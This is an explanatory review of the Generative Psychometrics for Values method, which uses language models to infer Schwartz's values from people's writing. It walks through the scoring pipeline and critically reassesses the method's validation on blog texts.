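# Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV): measuring the values of people and language models from their text

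## Values, questionnaires and the idea of measuring values from text

Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV) estimates the values of a person or an AI system from text they have written. It uses large language models, the programs behind modern chatbots. One model splits the text into short statements that each reveal something the author cares about. A second model scores each statement on a list of values supplied by the researcher, and the average scores form the author's value profile. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method in September 2024. The six authors, Haoran Ye, Yuhang Xie, Yuanyi Ren, Hanjun Fang, Xin Zhang and Guojie Song, all work at Peking University, in fields including AI, sociology and psychology. The conference version (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) appeared at the AI conference AAAI-25.

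Psychologists usually measure people's values with questionnaires, which require respondents who are alive, reachable and willing to answer. The Peking University group wanted a measure that works on text people have already produced, such as blogs, and does more than count words. They also wanted to apply it to language models, whose values have become a practical concern because so many people now take advice from them.

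### Schwartz's ten values

GPV accepts any list of values, but its tests on human writers use the theory of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz defines a value as a broad goal that guides a person's choices across many situations. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and within a family, whereas an opinion about one tax concerns only that tax. People hold many values and differ in how they rank them. The ranking matters because most actions serve some values and conflict with others. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), Schwartz gives the example of churchgoing, which may express tradition, conformity and security but conflict with hedonism and stimulation.

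In *Universals in the content and structure of values*, Schwartz (1992) identified ten values using evidence from 20 countries. He derived them from the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive.

| Value | Central goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to Change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to Change |
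| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between Openness to Change and Self-Enhancement |
| Achievement | Success that shows competence by social standards | Self-Enhancement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-Enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
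| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-Transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-Transcendence |

The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, so Universalism at the bottom is next to Self-Direction at the top on the circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement and Power are compatible because, as Schwartz explains in *Basic Human Values*, personal success tends to strengthen a person's social position, and vice versa. Achievement and Benevolence conflict because pursuing one's own success is likely to get in the way of helping others. Among the four groups of values, Openness to Change is opposite Conservation, and Self-Enhancement is opposite Self-Transcendence.

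The circle can also be used to predict how values relate to behaviour. If a behaviour correlates most strongly with Tradition, its correlation with the other values should shrink step by step in both directions around the circle. Anyone who builds a new measure of Schwartz's values can therefore check whether its scores reproduce the circle, as Ye and colleagues do for GPV.

Researchers have found the basic structure in samples from 67 nations, though individual samples often fit it imperfectly. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) reports that with the 40-item version of his best-known questionnaire, all ten values were distinct in only 44% of 97 samples, although 88% of the samples separated at least eight and merged a neighbouring pair. He also treats the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many values as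 they find useful, and a later version of the theory has 19. Since Schwartz's own questionnaire often merges neighbouring values, a new instrument that blurs a few of them is less of a concern than one that places opposite values side by side.

### How the questionnaire works

That questionnaire is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which Schwartz and colleagues published in 2001. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for Hedonism. Respondents rate how much like them this person is by ticking one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The portraits indicate values without presenting them as the topic, so respondents can answer without having worked out what their own values are. They compare the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the portrait, because the reverse might make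 them think about traits the portrait leaves out. A person's score for a value is the mean of their answers to its items.

Researchers seldom compare these raw means between people, because respondents use the scale differently. Some rate nearly everything as important and others keep to the middle. The usual remedy is centring, which *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how people judge a language model's reading of their values from casual chats, applied to a 57-item version of the PVQ. For each participant the researchers took the mean rating over all 57 items and subtracted it from the mean for each value:

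centred score = mean for the value − the person's mean over all items

Suppose Anna averages 5 over the whole questionnaire and gives Security a 5, while Ben averages 3 and gives Security a 4. Anna's raw Security score is higher, but subtracting each person's average gives centred scores of 0 for Anna and +1 for Ben, so Security stands out only among Ben's values. Schwartz wants this relative score because, in his theory, trade-offs between values drive behaviour.

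A person's centred scores have to balance around zero, so a value can seem to lose importance merely because the person rated other values higher. For that reason, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment on whether conversations with language models shift people's priorities, reports raw scores beside the centred ones. Schwartz's manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), separates the analyses that should use centring from those that should not. Borg and Bardi, in *Centering Ratings on Values*, note that he recommends raw scores for multidimensional scaling, the usual way to look for the circle of values. This technique draws the values as points on a map and puts strongly correlated ones close together.

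### The case against questionnaires and word counts

Ye and colleagues describe value measurement as a function that takes a list of values and some data about a person and returns one number per value. With a questionnaire, the data are the person's own ratings. They raise four objections to questionnaires. Answers suffer from response bias, meaning that they are affected by habits of answering that have little to do with the question, or by a wish to look good. Collecting answers takes time and money. The answers may not match how people really behave. Questionnaires also cannot be used on historical or other open-ended material, such as the diary of someone who has died.

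The first three complaints are weaker for the PVQ than this list implies. On bias, Schwartz cites studies from Finland and Israel in which people's tendency to present themselves favourably was unrelated to the values they reported. The cost per person is also modest, since most respondents finish the 40-item version in four to eight minutes. When students in Israel took the PVQ twice, two weeks apart, the correlation between their two scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 depending on the value. In Germany, over six weeks, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.82.

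Values are also linked to behaviour. Israeli economics students scored higher on Power than humanities students (3.54 against 2.66), as Schwartz had predicted. Some links are weak. In a South African sample of 3,210 people, alcohol use correlated at 0.12 with Hedonism and −0.18 with Tradition, both in the expected direction.

The complaint about historical text is valid and is the best reason to want a method like GPV. The claim that text also avoids response bias is less convincing. Bloggers choose what to publish and how to present themselves, so a blog post is also a kind of self-report.

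Psychologists had previously tried to measure values from text by counting words. The Personal Values Dictionary (PVD), the tool that GPV is compared with on human text, links each of Schwartz's values to a list of words and counts how often they occur. This takes little computation and works on any document, but it ignores context. In one example from Ye and colleagues, someone writes that becoming a pilot has been their goal since childhood, and the PVD counts "goal" towards Self-Direction, which seems fair. In another, a schoolchild finds some money and hands it to a police officer. The PVD counts "money" towards Power, though the act has more to do with Benevolence. The same child is pleased by a teacher's praise and hopes to do well in an exam, which suggests Achievement, but the passage contains none of the dictionary's words for that value. Ye and colleagues chose these passages themselves,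 so the examples show how errors arise but not how common they are.

Questionnaires and dictionaries are also limited to a list of values that experts fix in advance. A researcher who wants to measure a value outside Schwartz's ten has to write and test new questionnaire items or compile a new word list.

### What people notice

GPV's theoretical basis is the idea of selective perception, which Ye and colleagues take from the psychologists Postman, Bruner and McGinnies (1948). People attend to only some of what is around them, and their interests, needs and values influence which parts they pick out. A record of what somebody noticed is then evidence of what they value. Take a plan to build a new park. People who value Hedonism will dwell on the recreation it offers, and people who value Economic Efficiency will look at what it costs. (Economic Efficiency is not one of Schwartz's ten, so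 the example also shows why the authors wanted an open list.)

GPV's unit of measurement is the perception, a short, self-contained statement drawn from a text that shows what the writer values. For example, "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities" is a perception that supports Universalism. The GPV paper emphasizes how closely perceptions resemble questionnaire items. In a questionnaire, experts write the statements and respondents rate how much they agree. In GPV, the statements come from the respondent's own text, so nobody needs to ask whether the respondent agrees.

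What people notice plausibly reflects what they value, but this inference can fail in two ways. People also notice what they dislike, so someone who writes constantly about money may despise it. GPV deals with this by scoring whether a statement supports or opposes a value. The harder problem is that what people write about also depends on the occasion. An accountant who has to report on the park will discuss its cost whatever she cares about, and someone may not mention Security simply because nothing has threatened it lately. A questionnaire avoids this problem by giving everyone the same items.

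### Language models as test subjects

Conventional AI tests consist of tasks with correct answers, but there is no correct answer to how much a model should prize Tradition. Yet developers have put language models into search engines, schools and health care, where a model's leanings could affect many people. Existing questionnaires were a convenient way to look for such leanings, since a researcher only has to turn each item into a prompt and collect the ratings. The practice remains common, and *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) used the 40-item PVQ on language models this way. Researchers can do this without believing that models have inner lives. *Large language model psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field by Ye, Jin and colleagues, defines a model's "values" as measurable patterns in its responses.

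The trouble is that the ratings a model gives often disagree with what it writes when it can answer freely. The review by Ye, Jin and colleagues collects several likely reasons:

- Some models favour an answer because of where it stands. In one study of political surveys, models leaned towards whichever option carried the label "A", and once the researchers corrected for this the remaining answers looked random.
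- Others prefer high or low ratings regardless of content, or agree both with a statement and with its reverse.
- Models tend to give socially approved answers. They play down Hedonism when a researcher asks directly and reveal more of it in indirect prompts.
- Well-known questionnaires probably appear in the training data, so a model may be repeating a familiar pattern.

Choosing a number from 1 to 6 is also a different task from advising someone whether to leave their job, and users mostly want the advice. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares models' PVQ ratings with their responses to 104 real queries from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, and concludes that the questionnaires give a misleading picture of how the models behave.

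GPV and ValueBench both take the free-form approach. ValueBench, an earlier test from an overlapping team, turns questionnaire items into requests for advice. Free-form answers are closer to ordinary use, but they are harder to standardise and score, and they still depend on the questions the researcher chose to ask.

### Stability and validity

Ye and colleagues judge GPV by four standards from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement.

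- Stability means that one person's results agree across situations. A blogger whose posts about work support Benevolence should not oppose it in posts about family. (The repeat tests of the PVQ checked something slightly different, agreement over time.)
- Construct validity means that the scores show the structure that theory expects. People who score high on Power should tend to score low on Benevolence.
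- Concurrent validity means that the scores agree with another measure of the same thing. Among Israeli students, the correlation between the PVQ and Schwartz's older questionnaire for the same value ran from 0.44 for Conformity to 0.70 for Stimulation.
- Predictive validity means that the scores forecast something outside the test. A high Stimulation score this year might predict who takes up parachuting next year.

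## How GPV turns text into value scores

### From text to perceptions

GPV first uses a tool called semchunk to divide the text into chunks of 250 tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words, so a chunk is usually a paragraph or two. Ye and colleagues kept the chunks short to get better results from the parser, the language model that extracts the perceptions. But short chunks lose context. If a blogger introduces her sister in one chunk and calls her "she" in the next, the parser may be unable to identify the sister in the second chunk.

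The parser in the original study was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its prompt explains what values are, gives one worked example and sets four criteria:

- A perception must be value-laden and describe the author of the text, not someone the author mentions.
- It must be atomic, so that nobody could split it into smaller statements.
- It must make sense on its own, because the scoring model sees nothing else.
- Together, the perceptions must cover everything in the chunk that bears on the author's values.

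Four graduate students trained in psychology checked 88 perceptions that the parser had drawn from 20 blog segments. On average, they accepted 89.7% as value-laden and true of the author, 95.7% as atomic and 87.8% as self-contained. They also noted what the parser had missed, and by their count it had found 93.8% of the perceptions in the segments. These rates are good, but the sample is small. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the four students have similar backgrounds and that the blogs rarely touch on controversial subjects. Approving a statement is also easier than coming up with one, so students working from the raw blogs might have produced a different list.

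### The scoring formula

ValueLlama, the scoring model, takes one perception and one value at a time. It labels whether the perception is relevant to the value and whether it supports or opposes the value. The second label can also be "either", which means that more context is needed to decide. With Schwartz's ten values, each perception therefore requires twenty labels.

GPV uses the probabilities that ValueLlama assigns to the possible answers. For one perception and one value:

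score = p(support) − p(oppose), if p(relevant) is above 0.5 and the model's answer on valence is "support" or "oppose"

In all other cases, the value is unmeasured for that perception. Scores run from −1 for clear opposition to +1 for clear support. The author's final score for a value is the mean over the perceptions that received a score for it. GPV leaves out unmeasured perceptions rather than counting them as zero.

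### A worked example

Ye and colleagues compare GPV with the PVD using a schoolchild's diary, which fits into a single chunk. The diary mentions found money, the teacher's praise, the next exam, and a friendly desk mate who wants to become a pilot.

The table below uses two perceptions from the paper and adds one about the teacher's praise. The probabilities are invented to show how the formula works.

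| Perception | Value | p(relevant) | p(support) | p(oppose) | p(either) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting generously by giving found money to a police officer | Benevolence | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | +0.95 |
| Acting generously by giving found money to a police officer | Power | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | unmeasured |
| Pleasure at the teacher's praise | Achievement | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 | +0.86 |
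| Pleasure at the teacher's praise | Conformity | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | unmeasured |
| Desire to perform well on the next exam | Achievement | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 | +0.98 |
| Desire to perform well on the next exam | Self-Direction | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | +0.76 |

Power gets no score because its relevance is below 0.5, and Conformity gets none because the most likely answer on valence is "either". Achievement's score is the mean of 0.86 and 0.98, which is 0.92. The child's profile is Benevolence 0.95, Achievement 0.92 and Self-Direction 0.76, with no score for the other seven values.

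Besides "money" for Power, the PVD picks out "friendly" for Benevolence and "goal" for Self-Direction. Ye and colleagues object that "friendly" and "goal" describe the desk mate, not the child. GPV handles the desk mate better, extracting the child's appreciation of the friendship and scoring it under "Friend", a value outside Schwartz's ten. Still, the two results are closer than the criticism implies. Both tools attribute Benevolence and Self-Direction to the child, and they differ mainly in that the PVD adds Power while GPV adds Achievement. GPV infers Self-Direction from the child's wish to do well in an exam, which has little to do with independent thought.

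The example also shows how much interpretation the parser does. The child never mentions generosity, but the parser added the word "generously", which almost determines how ValueLlama will rate the sentence for Benevolence. The child could equally have handed in the money to follow the rules, and if the parser had described it that way, ValueLlama would have been more likely to link the sentence to Conformity.

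### How ValueLlama learned to score

Ye and colleagues made ValueLlama by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning means training a model further, in this case on examples of the task from two datasets.

ValueBench is both a test of language models and a collection of about two thousand questionnaire items covering 453 values from 44 psychological inventories. The researchers matched each item with the value it measures to form relevant pairs, and drew an equal number of irrelevant pairs at random. They took the valence labels from the questionnaires' keys, which specify whether agreeing with an item counts for or against the value. ValuePrism starts from real-life situations that people wrote down. A language model generated the values at stake in each situation and labelled their relevance and valence, and human annotators checked the labels'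 quality.

Training ran for four epochs, or passes through the data, and used QLoRA, which saves memory by freezing a compressed copy of the model and adjusting only a small set of added weights. The team wanted a small, open model that other researchers could afford to run on large collections of text, but concedes that a stronger general model with a better prompt might work equally well.

ValueLlama, GPV's scoring model, was trained partly on items from the kind of questionnaire GPV is meant to replace. Its scores for Achievement, for example, depend partly on how psychologists worded questionnaire items about Achievement. ValueBench includes the 40-item PVQ, so the training data may well include Schwartz's own portraits. Training on questionnaire items is a sensible way to teach a model what psychologists mean by a value, but it makes agreement between GPV and a questionnaire weaker evidence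 than agreement between two independently built measures would be.

### How accurate the scoring is

Before training ValueLlama, Ye and colleagues set aside 50 ValueBench values, with 200 items, for a test. They compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, a leading general model at the time, and Kaleido, a specialised model for value judgements.

| Model | Relevance | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama | 90.0% | 91.5% |
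| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Kaleido | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Of the 200 items in the valence test, 146 support their value and 54 oppose it, so a model that always answered "support" would score 73%. ValueLlama clearly does better than that, with 183 correct, but this is only eight more than GPT-4 Turbo's 175.

None of the 200 items is neutral, so the test doesn't measure how well ValueLlama identifies statements that neither support nor oppose a value, which GPV relies on whenever it discards a perception. The items are also tidy sentences that experts wrote to express one value each, so they are closer to ValueLlama's training data than to fragments of a blog. Accuracy on real perceptions could therefore be lower.

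Errors can also build up along the pipeline. If the published rates are accurate and mistakes at different steps are unrelated, a perception would be true of the author and receive the right relevance and valence about 74% of the time (0.897 × 0.900 × 0.915). Averaging over dozens of perceptions cancels much of the random error, but not errors that always go in the same direction.

### Favourable mentions are not the same as important values

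Ye and colleagues formally define the output of value measurement as the relative importance of each value to a person. GPV instead calculates how favourable the person's mentions of a value are on average, regardless of how many there are.

Suppose a blogger mentions Achievement forty times and Benevolence once. Thirty-two of the Achievement mentions score +0.9, and the other eight, which complain about overwork, score −0.5, so Achievement averages (32 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.5) / 40 = 0.62. The single Benevolence mention scores +0.95, which ranks Benevolence above Achievement.

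Something similar happens in the real data. The counts in the paper's stability analysis add up to 10,182 scored mentions of Stimulation across all the blogs and 1,492 of Benevolence, a ratio of nearly seven to one. Yet Ye and colleagues report that female bloggers average 0.761 on Stimulation and 0.751 on Benevolence, which suggests that the two values matter to them about equally.

GPV's average discards how often a theme appears. This fits poorly with the idea of selective perception, which treats that frequency as the natural evidence of a value. The PVD has the opposite weakness, since it ignores whether the writer is for or against a theme. Frequency is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the occasion for writing. Still, researchers who use GPV could report the number of mentions beside each average, so that readers can tell whether a score is based on one sentence or forty.

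The score of a single perception reflects the probability ValueLlama assigns to the sentence supporting the value, not the strength of the writer's feeling. "I like to help out now and then" and "I have given my life to helping others" both clearly support Benevolence, so both could score close to +1. The people who wrote these sentences could still give different answers on the PVQ.

### How much depends on the rater

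Another model in ValueLlama's place might label different text as relevant. Wu and Piper (2026) found large differences between two models' value labels in *Lessons Without Borders?*. They asked people in 14 language communities to write the morals of short story summaries. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each of the 588 morals for Schwartz's ten values, using the same prompt (a different one from GPV's). GPT-4o assigned none of the ten values to 35.9% of the morals, compared with 4.8% for Gemini. GPT-4o assigned Security to 17.3%, compared with 65.1% for Gemini. The percentages for all ten values add up to an average of 0.8 values per moral for GPT-4o and 2.4 for Gemini.

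The two models agreed on 85.3% of the yes-or-no labels and ranked the values by frequency in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.867). Wu and Piper suggest that the models apply different thresholds to similar judgements. If so, changing the rater would distort comparisons between people less than statements about how much anyone values Security. In GPV, a more lenient rater would include weaker mentions in the averages and score values that a strict rater leaves unmeasured.

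Raters also differ in which values they mix up. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked 21 language models which value each of 1,000 short Russian texts most clearly expressed. The 20 models with reliable output ranked the reference value first in 68.3% of cases and in their top three in 89.2%. About half of the errors were neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle, roughly twice the share expected by chance. Confusing neighbours is fairly harmless in itself, since Schwartz's own questionnaire often fails to separate them.

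Many of the errors run in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the Universalism texts as Benevolence, but only 2.9% of the Benevolence texts as Universalism. For example, they read a plea for equal treatment of everyone as a story about kindness to particular people. More text would not correct this bias. Across all the answers, the models overstated Openness to Change by 4.9 percentage points and understated Conservation by 3.0. The size of each confusion varied widely from model to model, so no single correction would work for all of them.

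In this study, ValueLlama was instead one of two models that selected the texts. It and GPT-4.1-mini each labelled 43,165 candidates, and they chose the same value for 14,516 of them, or 34%. Agreement ranged from 19% when ValueLlama chose Stimulation to 58% when it chose Power. Part of the disagreement arose because GPT-4.1-mini could answer "none". Agreement rises to about 41% without those answers, as calculated from the published rates. The comparison puts ValueLlama at a disadvantage because it was trained on English and normally scores short perceptions rather than whole messages. Still, this test is much larger than the one on 200 held-out items and uses much messier text, and ValueLlama's result is far weaker.

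People find the task difficult too. Chetvergov and colleagues had two people label each of the 1,000 final texts, and the pair chose the same value only 62.4% of the time, even though both models had already agreed on these texts. A good model can do better than a typical person. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) compared a language model's value ratings of 4,503 Twitter/X posts with the consensus of at least four human annotators. The model's typical error was 1.45 points, while an individual annotator's, measured against the other annotators, was 1.74. Language models can therefore rate values reasonably well, but each one needs checking on the kind of text it will score.

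### Code and weights

Other researchers can run such checks because much of GPV is public. The Peking University team shares ValueLlama's weights on Hugging Face, a website for distributing models, under the name Value4AI. The ValueBench data are also on Hugging Face. Value4AI's *Model Card for ValueLlama* lists English as the model's only language and restricts its intended use to research. In mid-2026, ValueLlama was still the only model on Value4AI's page and had not been updated since September 2024.

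The code that Ye and colleagues released uses ValueLlama as the default rater and lets the user choose the parser. Its examples use GPT-4o mini instead of the original study's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so anyone who wants to reproduce the published scores has to change that setting. The code can profile the people a text describes as well as its author. One example measures four characters in the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, using a list of each character's other names to find the passages about them.

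## What the tests on human bloggers show

### The bloggers

To test GPV on people, Ye and colleagues used the Blog Authorship Corpus, a public collection of posts gathered from blogger.com in 2004. Its 19,320 bloggers were 13 to 48 years old, with a median age of 23, and half were women, according to Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*. These psychologists used the same blogs to build the PVD.

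Ye and colleagues start from 9,660 blogs, exactly half of the full set of 19,320, and don't explain why. They kept a blog only if it stated the author's gender, ran to more than 1,000 words and contained no web links, asterisks, smileys or formatting code. That left 791 blogs, about one in twelve. Because a single smiley was enough to exclude a blog, people who wrote a lot or in a chatty style were more likely to be excluded.

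None of these bloggers filled in a values questionnaire, so the study could not compare GPV's scores with their self-reported values. All of its evidence on human writers is therefore indirect.

### Stability

GPV produced 48,888 scores for the 791 blogs, or about 62 per blogger. Ye and colleagues checked whether each score had the same sign as the blogger's average for that value. For example, if a blogger supports Tradition on average, a score that also shows support for Tradition counts as consistent. They found that 86.6% of the scores were consistent and concluded that GPV is stable.

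That figure is less impressive when compared with guessing. Of the 10,182 scores for Stimulation, 9,191 are positive, so someone who knew nothing about the individual bloggers could guess "supports" every time and be right in 90.3% of cases. Predictions from the bloggers' own averages are right in 90.4%. The table below repeats this calculation for all ten values, using the counts that Ye and colleagues published. The best guess is "supports" for every value except Conformity, where it is "opposes".

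| Value | Scores per blogger | Correct when guessing the usual sign | Correct when using the blogger's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 4.5 | 65.1% | 75.7% |
| Power | 2.6 | 83.1% | 89.0% |
| Security | 4.4 | 76.2% | 80.2% |
| Conformity | 6.5 | 72.5% | 76.4% |
| Universalism | 3.3 | 83.6% | 86.9% |
| Benevolence | 1.9 | 87.5% | 90.8% |
| Hedonism | 4.5 | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Achievement | 9.7 | 89.5% | 89.9% |
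| Stimulation | 12.9 | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Self-Direction | 11.4 | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| All ten | 61.8 | 84.5% | 86.6% |

Knowing whose blog a perception came from adds only about two percentage points. Even that figure overstates the gain, because each average includes the scores it is checked against. If a blogger has one scored perception about Power, it matches the average automatically. If there are two with opposite signs, the average takes the sign of the stronger one, so that one matches. The overstatement matters most for values with few scores, such as Benevolence and Power.

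This doesn't show that GPV is unstable. Even when nearly everyone supports a value, people differ in how strongly they support it, and a test that uses only the signs of the scores can't detect that. A better test would score two separate parts of each blog and correlate the results. Ponizovskiy and colleagues did this for the PVD with 1,235 bloggers from the corpus who had posted in both 2003 and 2004. After they adjusted for each person's overall use of value words, the correlation between the two years ranged from 0.16 for Power to 0.63 for Tradition, with a mean of 0.32. Ye and colleagues report no comparable figure for GPV.

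### The map of values

Ye and colleagues checked whether GPV reproduces Schwartz's circle by calculating how similar each pair of values was across the bloggers and mapping the values with multidimensional scaling. They made one map of the ten values and another of the four higher-order groups.

Values from the same group were mostly close together, and opposing groups were further apart. The main exception was Conservation (Security, Conformity and Tradition), which was far from all three other groups, although in the theory it borders both Self-Transcendence and Self-Enhancement. Ye and colleagues suggest that such deviations may reflect a difference between the values people report and the values their writing reveals.

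The way they measured similarity offers a simpler explanation. The main text of the paper mentions correlations, but the appendix specifies cosine similarity. For two values *a* and *b*, with one pair of scores per blogger:

cosine = Σ(a × b) / √(Σa² × Σb²)

A correlation does the same after subtracting each value's average across all bloggers, so it depends only on whether bloggers above average on one value are also above average on the other. Without that subtraction, the averages can largely determine the result. Suppose three bloggers score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on Power, and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on Benevolence. The correlation is −1, the strongest possible conflict, but the cosine is 1.90 / 1.94 = 0.98, so the two values would appear almost on top of each other on the map.

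In the blogs, seven of the values have average scores between about 0.59 and 0.80 for both men and women, while Security averages about 0.47, Tradition 0.24 and Conformity −0.42. These last three make up the Conservation group, and their mean is about 0.1. A group whose scores average near zero will tend to have a low cosine similarity with groups whose scores are nearly always high, so Conservation could appear separate from the other groups even if the bloggers' priorities followed Schwartz's circle. For the same reason, the closeness of the other values is weak evidence in GPV's favour.

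The negative average for Conformity may come from the word itself. Schwartz uses it to mean restraint towards others, but in everyday English it is mildly insulting, and the prompt that Ye and colleagues published gives ValueLlama only the name of the value. ValueLlama may therefore be measuring a dislike of following the crowd, which polite and considerate people can also have.

Even if the map used correlations, GPV could still count one perception towards several values, as it did with the schoolchild's exam. Values that ValueLlama often assigns together would then look related among the bloggers too. Ponizovskiy and colleagues assigned each word in the PVD to a single value to prevent this.

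Ye and colleagues also judged the maps by eye, although a numerical test exists. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) rotate their map towards a perfect circle and calculate how well the two match. They treat a coefficient above 0.9 as excellent.

### Agreement with the Personal Values Dictionary

To test concurrent validity, Ye and colleagues ran the PVD on the same blogs and correlated its scores with GPV's. The correlations between the two tools' scores for the same value are very weak. They are highest for Achievement (0.14), Benevolence and Stimulation (both 0.13), and practically zero for Hedonism (0.002) and Power (0.0004). Their mean is about 0.07, which is roughly the minimum for significance at the 5% level with 791 people. The threshold is higher for values that GPV could not score in every blog. Even for Achievement,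 the two tools share only about 2% of their variance.

Only five of the ten PVD scores correlate most strongly with the GPV score for the same value. The PVD's Power score correlates at 0.13 with GPV's Achievement score, far more than with GPV's Power score, which is understandable because the two values are neighbours. Two other results are odd. The PVD's Hedonism score has its highest correlation with GPV's Tradition score (0.09), and its Security score correlates at −0.15 with GPV's Tradition score, although Security and Tradition belong to the same group.

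Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations are "not strong" but argue that most have the sign the theory predicts. They attribute disagreements between the two tools to the PVD ignoring context, and give the schoolchild's diary as an example. The PVD does make such mistakes, but it also measures how often a value comes up rather than how favourably the writer speaks of it, so the tools could disagree even if both worked well.

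However, this defence undermines the test. We would expect a near-zero correlation if GPV were accurate and the PVD were mostly noise, but also if the reverse were true. Ye and colleagues chose the PVD because they consider it well established and valid. If its errors are bad enough to explain the disagreement, the remaining agreement is weak evidence of GPV's accuracy.

### How well the dictionary matches questionnaires

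Tests of the PVD itself show how strongly agreement with it could support GPV. Unlike Ye and colleagues, Ponizovskiy and colleagues had texts and questionnaire answers from the same people. In one dataset, 767 people had written one essay about their values and another about what they had done in the past week. The other dataset contained the Facebook updates of 1,339 people. Everyone had also completed Schwartz's older questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey.

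In the essays, seven of the ten values correlated significantly with their questionnaire counterparts (0.12 to 0.31). On Facebook, where nobody had asked people to write about their values, six values did (0.10 to 0.16). Power, Security and Conformity did not correlate significantly in either dataset.

The researchers also compared each person's whole ranking of values across the two methods. The average correlation was 0.41 for the essays and 0.33 for Facebook, but part of this is because most people rank values fairly similarly. Removing the typical ranking lowered the correlations to 0.20 and 0.10. For comparison, an earlier study found a correlation of 0.66 when someone close to the person filled in the questionnaire on their behalf.

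The failures suggest that public writing is also biased. People who wrote more about power and security tended to report valuing Self-Direction, and people who wrote more about benevolence tended to report valuing Conformity. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suspect that readers approve of some values more than others, so writing about power takes some independence, while writing about benevolence meets expectations. They recommend treating references to values in text as a separate indicator that complements questionnaires. This possible bias weakens Ye and colleagues' claim that GPV avoids response bias because it doesn't use questionnaires.

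The essays could also be used for the test that GPV still lacks, in which GPV would score them and those scores would be correlated with the writers' questionnaire answers. This would show whether GPV improves on the dictionary's correlations of 0.12 to 0.31.

### Men and women

In their last test, Ye and colleagues compare male and female bloggers. Earlier questionnaire research found that men on average give more weight to Power, Stimulation, Hedonism, Achievement and Self-Direction, and women to Benevolence and Universalism. The GPV results differ in the expected direction for all seven values. Ponizovskiy and colleagues, summarising the same research, also list Security as a value that women rate higher, but GPV gives the opposite result for Security.

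| Value | Men | Women | Difference | Expected to be higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.691 | 0.751 | 0.060 | Women |
| Universalism | 0.593 | 0.649 | 0.056 | Women |
| Power | 0.626 | 0.587 | 0.039 | Men |
| Stimulation | 0.797 | 0.761 | 0.036 | Men |
| Achievement | 0.757 | 0.725 | 0.032 | Men |
| Self-Direction | 0.777 | 0.748 | 0.029 | Men |
| Hedonism | 0.745 | 0.736 | 0.009 | Men |
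| Security | 0.478 | 0.459 | 0.019 | Women (men scored higher) |

The differences are tiny on a scale from −1 to +1. Ye and colleagues report neither a significance test nor how much scores vary among bloggers of the same gender, so it is unclear whether the differences exceed chance.

Still, this is the most encouraging of the four results. Men and women have almost identical averages across all ten values (0.530 and 0.522), so the pattern doesn't arise simply because one gender scores higher overall. Subtracting these averages leaves every expected difference in place except the one for Hedonism, which shrinks to nearly zero. GPV also does better than the PVD on Universalism. Using the PVD, Ponizovskiy and colleagues found that women referred to Universalism less often than men in all three collections of text where they compared the genders, including these blogs.

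Ye and colleagues call this predictive validity, but the test doesn't forecast anything, since the bloggers' gender was already on record when GPV scored their posts. Psychologists would usually call it a known-groups comparison, which checks whether a measure separates groups that other research has found to differ. The test is reasonable but lenient, because a tool could get the small average gap between men and women right while ranking the individuals within each group almost at random.

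### Text and questionnaires in later studies

Later work has come closer to making the missing comparison, but it used methods other than GPV, so its results show what is possible from text rather than how well GPV works. In *AI and My Values*, 20 people chatted with a chatbot for a month, writing an average of about 159 messages each. A language model then used the chats to predict their answers to the 57-item PVQ. Its predictions agreed moderately with the participants' own answers, but it overestimated Self-Direction and underestimated Tradition. Some participants objected that it read too much into things they had happened to mention. Thirteen of the 20 came away convinced that AI can understand human values, though this doesn't show that the predictions were accurate.

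Results for whole countries are worse. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) extracted Schwartz's values from Reddit posts in communities linked to 32 countries and compared them with national questionnaire results. The average rank correlation was −0.03, which is almost no relationship. Reddit users may differ from the people who answer national surveys, so the scoring may not be the cause. The same method did better within the United States, where its scores correlated at 0.63 with a survey of how religious each state is.

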